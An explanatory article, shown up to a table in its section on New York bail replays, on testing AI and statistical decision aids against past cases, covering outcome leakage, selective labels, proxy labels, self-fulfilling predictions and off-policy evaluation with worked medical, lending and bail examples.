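# Testing AI Decision Aids on Past Cases with Known Outcomes

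## What it means to test an aid on cases already decided

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation before they decide a case. Doctors use them to spot patients who are about to get worse. Judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and lawyers and analysts use them to forecast how a lawsuit or political event will end. Some aids are formulas with a handful of inputs, while others are large language models that process the whole case file.

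To find out whether an aid's answers are any good, researchers usually take cases that ended months or years ago, work out what the aid would have answered at the time, and compare that answer with what happened. This kind of test is a replay, which medical papers tend to call retrospective evaluation and people in finance call backtesting. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes the medical version as offline evaluation on real clinical data from the past, with no influence on ongoing care. A replay is safe because nobody acts on the aid's answers, but for the same reason a good score is direct evidence about the answers and only indirect evidence about the care.

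### The steps of a replay

In an invented example, a nurse records a hospital patient's vital signs at 08:00, including a raised pulse and a mild fever. At 09:00 a doctor orders antibiotics. At 14:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. After discharge, a coder reviews the chart and assigns a diagnostic code for sepsis, which the hospital uses for billing. The hospital now wants to know whether a sepsis aid would have given a useful warning if a doctor had consulted it at 08:30.

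The researchers begin by choosing the past cases, for instance every adult who came through the ward in one year, with sepsis or without.

Next they fix the decision time, when the aid would have had to answer. The aid may use only information available by then. Here the decision time is 08:30, five and a half hours before the outcome at 14:00. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* treats it as a mark of quality when researchers state the decision time and the gap before the outcome, justify the choice and enforce it. Choosing a decision time is harder for patients who never developed sepsis, because they have no onset time from which to count back. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes the common mistake of cutting sepsis patients' records at onset but keeping the whole stay for everyone else. The length of the record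 then reveals which patients developed sepsis, as does anything that typically happens near discharge, such as weaning a patient off a ventilator.

Then comes the laborious part, which is to rebuild the inputs as they stood at the decision time.

| Time | Entry in the record | May an aid consulted at 08:30 use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:00 | Vital signs | Yes, if the nurse had entered them by 08:30 |
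| 09:00 | Antibiotic order | No. It reflects a doctor's suspicion half an hour later |
| 14:00 | Sepsis criteria met | No. This is the outcome itself |
| After discharge | Diagnostic code for sepsis | No. The coder had the whole stay in view |

The condition in the first row matters because an aid at 08:30 could not have used a pulse that the nurse measured at 08:00 but typed in at 08:50. Researchers therefore need the time of entry as well as the time of measurement. *From Sentiment to Signal* similarly requires researchers to verify that every note used for a prediction was written before the moment of that prediction. Not every database allows such a check. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that MIMIC, a public collection of emergency and intensive care records from one American hospital, holds only the final set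 of diagnostic codes and no log of changes to them.

Some researchers call the ban on later information the "no time machine rule". *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the rule is too simple, and the invented patient shows one reason. If the decision time moves to 10:00, the antibiotic order is an hour old and the aid may use it. But the order exists because a doctor already suspected an infection, so an aid that raises its score because of the order gives that doctor very little new information, even though the higher score would still improve the aid's results in the replay.

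The researchers then run the aid on each case and score its answers against the outcome labels, the recorded answers that count as correct. Here, the label is whether the patient met the sepsis criteria later that day.

### Two common scores

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the aid ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose an aid gives five patients a probability of sepsis. The two who later develop sepsis were given 0.8 and 0.4, and the three who do not were given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each sepsis patient with each of the others makes six pairs. The 0.8 is higher than all three of the other patients' forecasts, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The aid ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83.

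The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast $p$ and what happened, $y$, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the same five patients, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.172. A lower average is better. Someone who gave every patient the group's overall rate of 0.4 would get 0.24, so the aid does better.

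One score can change while the other stays the same. Halving all five forecasts keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. The Brier score worsens to 0.223, mostly because the two sepsis patients now have forecasts of only 0.4 and 0.2. The halved forecasts would still work for a ward that uses them only to decide whom to see first, but not for one that starts treatment above a fixed probability.

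### Why replays dominate

The main advantage of testing an aid on past cases is that the outcomes already exist. A hospital can run an aid on ten thousand old admissions overnight, while a live test has to wait for patients to arrive and for their illnesses to run their course. Wrong answers in a test on old cases harm nobody. Researchers can also run two versions of an aid on exactly the same cases, which is impossible on a ward. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls for far more testing of what aids do in use, but acknowledges that randomised experiments are costly and can be ethically fraught.

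Commercial incentives have the same effect. Most AI medical devices enter the American market on the basis of "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, which does not require a new trial on patients. Investors also value start-ups more for clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than for evidence of clinical benefit, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

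FDA records suggest that most AI medical devices are tested only on past cases, though the records are incomplete. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 305 summaries gave the timing of data collection, and 252 of those (83%) described retrospective data alone. Six devices had a randomised trial. For radiology, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counts 717 devices with usable documents, of which 33 (5%) were tested prospectively and 56 (8%) were tested with a human in the loop. Abulibdeh and colleagues extended the census to December 2025 and could link 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients,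 such as survival. They found the trials through links in FDA documents, so they will have missed some, but it would take a great many missing trials to change this pattern.

Testing of language models is less advanced. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Most used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions, while 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Even a replay on real records is therefore better evidence than the typical study in this field.

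### Four ways a replay can mislead

Outcome leakage is any route by which information from after the decision time reaches the aid. On the invented timeline, both the antibiotic order and the diagnostic code would carry such information. Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone and got AUROCs of about 0.97. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest and brain death. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome within the same hospital stay, and found that 37 used codes from that stay as inputs. Language models add a second route, called contamination, in which the training data may already include the case and its outcome, for instance in a published case report or a court judgment.

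Hindsight may also shape the labels. Suppose the hospital asks a senior doctor to review the chart and say whether the patient already needed treatment at 08:30. The reviewer knows what happened at 14:00, so a raised pulse and a mild fever look more ominous. One way to avoid this problem is to use a label that doesn't require such a judgement. *Towards clinically interpretable machine learning in emergency surgery*, a study of patients with abdominal pain, used whether surgeons operated within 24 hours as its outcome, partly because hindsight bias makes it hard to establish afterwards whether an operation was necessary. But this label records what surgeons did, so anyone who uses it to measure what patients needed is using a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest.

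The third problem would remain even with perfect records and impartial reviewers, because the past decision itself affects the outcome. Suppose the antibiotics in the invented case had worked and the patient had never met the sepsis criteria. An aid that gave a probability of 0.8 at 08:30 might have been right about where the patient was heading, but the replay would count a false alarm, and the case would add 0.64 to the sum of squared gaps instead of 0.04. In other settings, the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Liu and colleagues discuss this problem, which is usually called selective labels.

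Finally, people may not use the aid as the replay assumes. The doctor at 08:30 might ignore the warning, or might have been about to order antibiotics anyway. Too many alerts can wear staff down, a risk that Liu and colleagues raise about the Epic sepsis model, a widely used commercial aid that flagged 18% of all hospital patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a language-model aid in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records after the fact and found that the aid's treatment guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, yet the clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes presumably needed no change, so 62% is not the rate at which clinicians ignored good advice. The evidence on bad advice is clearer. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 such recommendations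 ended up in the final notes.

### AAPHelp

Around 1970, Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds built AAPHelp, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A clinician filled in a structured paper form, and the program used Bayes' rule to combine how common each disease was with how often it produced the patient's symptoms. In Leeds the group tested it on 304 live patients against unaided clinicians, in what would now count as a silent run, and it did better than even the most senior of them, according to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. It was right 92% of the time. In Copenhagen the figure was 65%, according to Lilford in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, who attributes the drop to a different mix of patients and referrals. Hasman explains that referral habits change how common each disease is among the patients who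 arrive, which is one of the two quantities in Bayes' rule, and that clinicians at different sites understood the same terms on the form differently. Other tools also did worse away from where they were developed. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of many such tools using the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when a tool was tested where it was developed, and three times as high when developers tested their own tool.

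Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* that AAPHelp's accuracy also fell over time, from 78% to 55% over 15 years at one Scottish centre, while the resident doctors' accuracy held steady. One of them, who had worked on the original program, recalls an unpublished finding that doctors gradually stopped consulting it on obvious cases, which left it with the hard ones. That could explain part of the fall, though perhaps not much. In a study of eight British hospitals, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) found that the program was right in 68.2% of the cases doctors put through it, and including the cases they had skipped as obvious raised this only to just over 70%. In the same study, doctors' first diagnoses were right 45.7% of the time beforehand, 56.7% when they used a structured form without the computer, and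 64.8% when they used both. More than half of the gain came from the form, and a replay of the program's answers would not have measured that part.

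## Theory: outcomes that past decisions hid or changed

A patient with abdominal pain either has appendicitis or does not, whatever the doctor decides. The researchers who tested AAPHelp could therefore wait for the final diagnosis and count how often the program had been right. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such outcomes decision-independent. But many aids for judges, lenders and doctors predict something that happens after the decision and partly because of it, such as a new arrest, a default or a death. Better record-keeping cannot fill all the gaps in a replay of such an aid.

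### What the record leaves out

Statisticians describe these gaps with potential outcomes. For each case, $Y(d)$ is the outcome that would follow if the decision were $d$. In a bail case, let $D=1$ if the judge releases the defendant until trial and $D=0$ if the judge keeps them in jail, and let $Y=1$ if the defendant commits a new offence before trial. Every defendant has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, but the record contains only $Y(D)$, the outcome under the judge's actual decision. For a jailed defendant, this is $Y(0)$, which is trivially 0. A risk score is meant to predict $Y(1)$, which cannot be observed for that defendant.

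*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation "selective labels". Hospitals face it too, since they may learn that a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor ordered the test.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 140 reoffend, a failure rate of 20%. An algorithm deciding alone would also have released 700, though a slightly different group.

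| Group | Defendants | Reoffended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and algorithm both release | 600 | 100 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 40 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 200 | Unknown, but the same for both |

The algorithm's failures are the 100 known ones plus however many of the people in the third row would have reoffended. If none of them would have reoffended, its failure rate is 100/700, or 14.3%. If all of them would have, it is 200/700, or 28.6%. The judge's 20% lies inside that range, so nobody can tell from the record whether the judge or the algorithm is better. More data would not help if the proportions stayed the same, because even a million defendants would give the same range.

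The algorithm is better than the judge if fewer than 40 of the 100 people with unknown outcomes would have reoffended, and worse if more would have. This holds however one weighs an unnecessary detention against a mistaken release, because both release 700 people and differ on only 100 of them.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the general result, which is due to Ben-Michael and colleagues. Let a mistaken release cost 1 and an unnecessary detention cost $\ell$, and let $A=1$ mean that the algorithm would release. The difference in average cost between human and algorithm then lies in a range of width

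$$(1+\ell)\,\Pr(D=0,\ A=1).$$

The probability is the share of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would have accepted, here 100 in 1,000. D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Repayment data showed whether the model was right to refuse a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no such data for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved. Researchers can therefore use a replay to check an aid's extra refusals but not its extra approvals, which is a limitation if the aid is meant to jail fewer people or lend to more.

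The notation $Y(1)$ relies on the assumption that a person's outcome depends only on the decision made about them, not on who or what made it or on what happened to anyone else. If defendants behave better when a judge has explained their release to them in person, outcomes under the judge are a poor guide to outcomes under an algorithm, even for the 600 people in the first row.

### Filling the gap from similar cases

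Researchers often estimate the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar files. This assumes that $Y(1)$ is independent of $D$ given the recorded characteristics $X$. The 600 people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release reoffended at a rate of 16.7%. If the 100 people whose outcomes are unknown are like them, about 17 would have reoffended, and the algorithm's failure rate would also be 16.7%, clearly lower than the judge's.

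But the judge was in the courtroom and may have heard a threat that never reached the file. If half of the 100 would have reoffended, the algorithm's rate is 150/700, or 21.4%, and the judge is better. The record is the same in both cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) notes that much of the computer science literature nevertheless relies on this assumption.

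*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the European Court of Human Rights. Seven judges decide a case in a Chamber, and some cases go on to the Grand Chamber, which may decide differently. A case that ended in the Chamber therefore has no certain label for a model of Grand Chamber decisions. The paper also points out that nobody can verify that the decision to appeal depends only on what is in the dataset. It compares nine ways of supplying the missing label. For example, if a Chamber finds a violation by 4–3, the label is 1 if one assumes the majority was right, 0 if one assumes the minority was right, and 4/7 if one uses the share of votes.

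Even with a complete file, the method needs some released defendants of every kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this condition, known as positivity, rarely holds. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them are ever released, any estimate of what they would do if released has to be extrapolated from other kinds of defendants.

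Medical datasets sometimes use a cruder rule and count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies cases where this error is larger for some groups than for others, a problem it calls disparate censorship. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients in each of two groups are ill, and that doctors test 16 of the ill patients in one group but only 8 in the other. The dataset then shows half as much illness in the second group, although the true rates are equal. In a replay, a model that copies this error scores better than one that gives both groups the correct risk.

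### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. One judge might jail a defendant whom another would release, so a lenient judge's record contains outcomes that a strict judge's record lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their contraction method on this, and Kleinberg and colleagues used it in a study of bail in New York.

Suppose a second judge draws from the same pool and also sees 1,000 defendants, but releases 900, of whom 225 reoffend. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 200 with the highest scores. If 110 of those 200 reoffended, then 115 of the remaining 700 did, or 16.4%. The strict judge also released 700 defendants, and 20% of them reoffended. No outcomes are missing from this comparison, because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants the algorithm ranked.

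The 16.4% is a joint result of the algorithm and the lenient judge, however, because the judge's 100 detentions still stand. Suppose the algorithm alone would have released 30 of those 100 people, and that 106 of its other 670 releases reoffended. The outcomes for the 30 are unknown, but that is far fewer than are missing with the strict judge. The algorithm's failure rate is therefore between 106/700 (15.1%) and 136/700 (19.4%). Both ends are below 20%, so we can settle a question from the lenient judge's record that we couldn't settle from the strict judge's.

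This only works if the two judges receive similar cases. If the lenient judge sits on weekends and sees mostly shoplifters, the comparison is invalid. The method also cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and the result depends on how many cases that judge heard.

Judges may differ in skill as well as in leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses a study of radiologists in which those who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also missed it more often in sick ones. If the radiologists had differed only in how cautious they were, those who made more of one error would have made fewer of the other. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the algorithm's results under contraction will partly reflect that judge's skill.

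D'Amour adds that contraction leaves some information unused because it relies only on the most lenient decision-maker. In a randomised comparison of two lending policies, researchers can count the known repayers from one policy and the known defaulters from the other, including only applicants the algorithm would accept. No applicant can be both, so combining the two groups narrows the range of possible answers without double counting.

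Is it possible to get an exact answer instead of a range? Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned judge, $Z$, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Under one further condition,

$$\Pr(Y(1)=1\mid X)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY,\,Z\mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\,Z\mid X)}.$$

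With two judges, the right-hand side is the number of extra reoffenders per extra release. If all the defendants in the example look alike on paper, that is $(225-140)/(900-700)$, or 42.5%. The further condition is, roughly, that the extra people the lenient judge releases are no riskier than everyone else with the same file. But judges try to detain the riskiest people first, which can violate this condition. In this example, 42.5% is impossible, because even if all 100 of the lenient judge's detainees would have reoffended, the total would be 325 in 1,000, or 32.5%. Chen, Li and Mao describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong, and derive ranges for cases where those conditions fail.

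*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) instead estimates the failure rate of a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge, who releases nearly everyone, by extrapolating from real judges with high release rates. For example, if the failure rate is 20% for a judge who releases 70% of defendants and 25% for one who releases 90%, a straight line through those points gives 27.5% at full release. A curve would give a different estimate, and no judge in the example releases enough defendants to show which is right. The choice between them matters less when the extrapolation is shorter. The paper's corrected algorithm, built with New York City data, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than that of a conventional algorithm. That figure also depends on the extrapolation, because nobody observes the true error for jailed defendants.

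### Treating agreement as the answer

Contraction works only when judges disagree, so De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 to use the cases in which experts agree. They train a model to predict the human decision and select cases where the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%. They label those cases with the experts' implied prediction.

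The researchers tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each child. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the label was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers confidently dismissed only a few calls. On partly simulated data, where the researchers had made the confident dismissals correct, a model trained only on investigated calls did very badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this. The simulation is good evidence that the danger exists, but not that real experts are right when they agree.

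In the bail example, suppose that nearly every judge would jail the 100 people in the third row of the table. The method then counts all of them as reoffenders, and the algorithm's failure rate becomes 28.6%, the worst possible value. The algorithm scores badly because it disagreed with the judges, so the method is a poor way to test whether an algorithm improves on them. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues extend the method to data in which only one expert saw each case. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and that the records alone cannot rule this out.

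### Reporting a range

The remaining option is to report the range itself, and to narrow it only with assumptions that readers can judge for themselves. Rambachan and colleagues start from the difference between refused and accepted people with the same file:

$$\delta(x)=\Pr(Y(1)=1\mid D=0,\,X=x)-\Pr(Y(1)=1\mid D=1,\,X=x).$$

Setting $\delta(x)$ to zero assumes that unrecorded factors don't matter. Allowing any possible value gives the full range of failure rates, 14.3% to 28.6% in the example. A middle option is to assume that refused people are at most $\Gamma$ times as likely to fail as accepted people with the same file. If the 100 unknown defendants resemble the 600 on paper, and $\Gamma$ is 2, then between 17 and 33 of them would have reoffended, and the algorithm's failure rate is between 16.7% and 19.0%. The judge has the lower failure rate only if more than 40% of the unknown defendants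 would have reoffended, which requires a $\Gamma$ above 2.4 because 40% is 2.4 times 16.7%. People who know the court can then debate whether judges' private information is that good.

Rambachan and colleagues applied this to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which ended in a loan. Judged on funded loans alone, a credit score had an AUROC of 0.637. Under the mild assumption that unfunded applicants were up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same file, the AUROC for all applicants could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The score's squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes. This finding was more robust, because the difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default.

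A regulator may instead ask whether some other algorithm would be fairer without being less accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier, meaning the algorithms that nobody can make fairer or more accurate without giving something up. Missing outcomes make both the current algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain, and any assumption about those outcomes has to be the same for both. The economists measure accuracy by classification error and fairness by how equally the two groups receive the favourable decision. With those measures, they can test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A range can therefore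 sometimes support a firm conclusion. They have not yet applied the method to real cases.

These methods are hard to check because the outcomes needed to check them are missing from the real data, so researchers simulate those outcomes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026), for example, uses real defendants and risk scores from a bail experiment but simulates the outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design such simulations around the problem their method solves, which can make the method look more reliable than it is.

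### Labels that stand in for something else

Even for released defendants, the record may not show the outcome that matters, because courts know about new arrests rather than new offences. Guerdan and colleagues write $Y^*$ for the outcome the decision-maker cares about and $Y$ for the proxy label in the data.

Suppose 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. An aid that rates people in the first district as twice as likely to reoffend is wrong, yet it does well in a replay scored on rearrests. The same rearrest rates would appear if the police arrested the same share of reoffenders in both districts and defendants in the first reoffended twice as often. As *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains for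 medical diagnoses, observational data alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

A decision can also change the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise their medical costs while improving their health, so an aid that uses cost to measure need would count the improvement as a deterioration. In the hotline data, using removal from the home as a proxy for risk misses at-risk children whom a social worker could help without separating the family.

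Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a model against several proxies, because a model that predicts only the label it was trained on has probably learned something peculiar to that label. They also describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which evaluators imagine that the aid predicts its label perfectly and list the problems that would remain. A higher score in a replay can't fix those problems.

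### Outcomes that treatment changed

In bail cases, one of the two potential outcomes is trivial, but in medicine both matter, and treatment can make the sickest patients appear to be at low risk. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a severe infection, and 60 of them would die without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and 5 die. Another 100 patients have a mild infection and get no treatment, and 10 die. The recorded death rate for the severe infection is therefore half that of the mild one.

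An aid trained on these records would put the severe patients at the back of the queue. A replay on the following year's records would confirm its ranking if doctors kept treating patients as before. A better-informed aid might correctly estimate that each severe patient has a 0.6 chance of death without treatment. Its Brier score on those patients would be 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for an aid that predicted 0.05.

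The 5% figure correctly describes the risk under current care, which a hospital needs when planning for the number of deaths or intensive care beds. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk without treatment, $Y(0)$, and preferably the risk with treatment too. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues showing that ordinary training and testing underestimate the risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help. The positivity problem also applies here, because there are no untreated severe patients from whom to estimate the risk without treatment.

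### Aids that change the outcomes they predict

Once doctors use an aid, its warnings affect the outcomes. Suppose an aid flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. When no one acts on the flags, 50 of the flagged patients die, as do 50 of the other 900. The table shows how the same flags would score for each of two ways doctors might respond.

| What doctors do with a flag | Deaths among 100 flagged | Deaths among 900 others | AUROC |
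| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (silent run) | 50 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Give extra care that works | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Withhold a treatment that would have helped | 80 | 50 | 0.80 |

The aid's score falls sharply in the second row, where using it saves 30 lives, and improves in the third, where using it causes 30 deaths.

The problem in the second row makes it harder to monitor medical aids after their release. *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (Ansari, Baur and colleagues, 2025) explains that an aid which prompts effective treatment can appear to deteriorate because the treatment prevents the events the aid predicted. A hospital that retrains or switches off every aid with a falling AUROC could therefore remove the ones that work. Aids also decay for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the mix of patients, and the hospital can't tell from the score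 alone which has happened.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes cases like the third row. Its example is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Suppose fast-growing tumours shorten life but also respond best to radiation. A model correctly predicts that patients with such tumours will die early, doctors withhold radiation to spare them the burden, and the patients die even earlier. The model still ranks patients as well as before, or better. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because its forecasts can stay correct only if its use has changed nothing. In the table, a forecast of 50% for flagged patients is correct only in the first row.

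These effects can combine with selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who publishes a scoring model, accepts the people who score above a threshold, sees outcomes only for them, and then trains the next model. People may change their behaviour in response to the published model. Suppose a bank's first model wrongly scores self-employed applicants as bad risks. The bank rejects them and never sees any of them repay, so it has no data to correct the mistake in its second model. A replay on the bank's records would not detect the mistake either, because the rejected applicants have no recorded outcomes.

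### Scoring treatments that doctors did not give

Some aids recommend a treatment instead of estimating a risk. In a replay, the recommended treatment often differs from the one the doctor gave, so the record doesn't show how the patient would have fared on the aid's advice. Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to estimate that outcome from old records. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action $A$ in each state $S$. The state is everything recorded about the patient at that moment, and the reward $R$ measures how well things turned out. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2026) uses the same terms.

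The standard method, importance weighting, counts a patient more heavily if their treatment was likely under the new policy $\pi$ and unlikely under the doctors' policy $\pi_0$:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(A_{it}\mid S_{it})}{\pi_0(A_{it}\mid S_{it})}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $T$ is the number of decisions for each patient. For example, with a single decision, if doctors gave a high dose to 10 of 100 similar patients and the new policy would give it to all 100, then each of the 10 gets a weight of 10, so that together they represent all 100, and the other 90 get a weight of zero.

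The number of usable patients shrinks quickly over a series of decisions. Suppose the new policy always recommends one specific action, and doctors choose it half of the time. A single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. After ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 has a treatment history that matches throughout, so 10,000 records yield about ten usable patients. Three days of four-hourly decisions make 18, and only one patient in 262,144 would match on all of them, so the same records would probably yield no usable patients. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, about 180 of the 10,000 would remain after 18 decisions.

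The patients who remain do not count equally. Suppose ten patients match, one with a weight of 900 and nine with a weight of 20 each. A common variant of the formula divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps an estimated survival rate between 0 and 100%. The first patient then carries 900/1,080, or 83%, of the total weight, so the policy's estimated survival rate is at least 83% if that patient lived and at most 17% if that patient died. Statisticians summarise the problem with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is 1.4 for these ten patients.

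The best-known example is the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The researchers divided intensive care records into four-hour steps, assigned each step one of 750 patient states and one of 25 dose combinations, and used reinforcement learning to find the policy with the best expected survival. They trained 500 versions on about 17,000 admissions in the MIMIC database, chose one based on its estimated value, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions from a second database. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

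The mortality pattern is weak evidence. Doctors give large doses to patients who are doing badly, so a policy that always recommended low doses would also match the doses given to patients who were likely to survive. The importance-weighted estimate adjusts for the patient's recorded state, but not for anything else the doctor saw at the bedside. Testing on a second database helps guard against lucky results, a real danger when picking the best of 500 versions, but it doesn't remove this bias, because doctors in other hospitals also treat the sickest patients most aggressively.

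Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used sepsis to illustrate both the missing factors and the small number of patients behind such estimates. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it was clinically sound. Festor and colleagues, who included some of the original developers, replied in part in 2022. They defined four hazardous situations and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. This comparison provides useful evidence about safety without estimating survival under treatments that patients never received, but it provides little evidence about whether the policy would save lives.

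Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add one drug, vasopressin, to a patient's treatment. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower among those whose doctors had acted as the learned rule recommended. Far more patients match a rule about starting one drug than a rule that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. But the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The case for treating the additional patients therefore depends on results from patients whose doctors had some reason to start the drug, which the database may not record.

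## Replays of bail and recidivism decisions

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) replayed these decisions to see whether an algorithm would have made better ones. Their records cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the main sample, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court.

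The algorithm estimated the chance that a defendant would fail to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the city's release decisions as based on this prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were the current charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. Judges had all of this at the hearing, so the algorithm used no information that became available only later.

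In the simulation, the algorithm ranks defendants by risk and jails the riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues report that this could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failure to appear in court. For every 1,000 defendants, these percentages translate roughly as follows:

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Fail to appear |
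| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 264 | 736 | 112 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 264 | 736 | 84 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed appearances | 153 | 847 | 112 |

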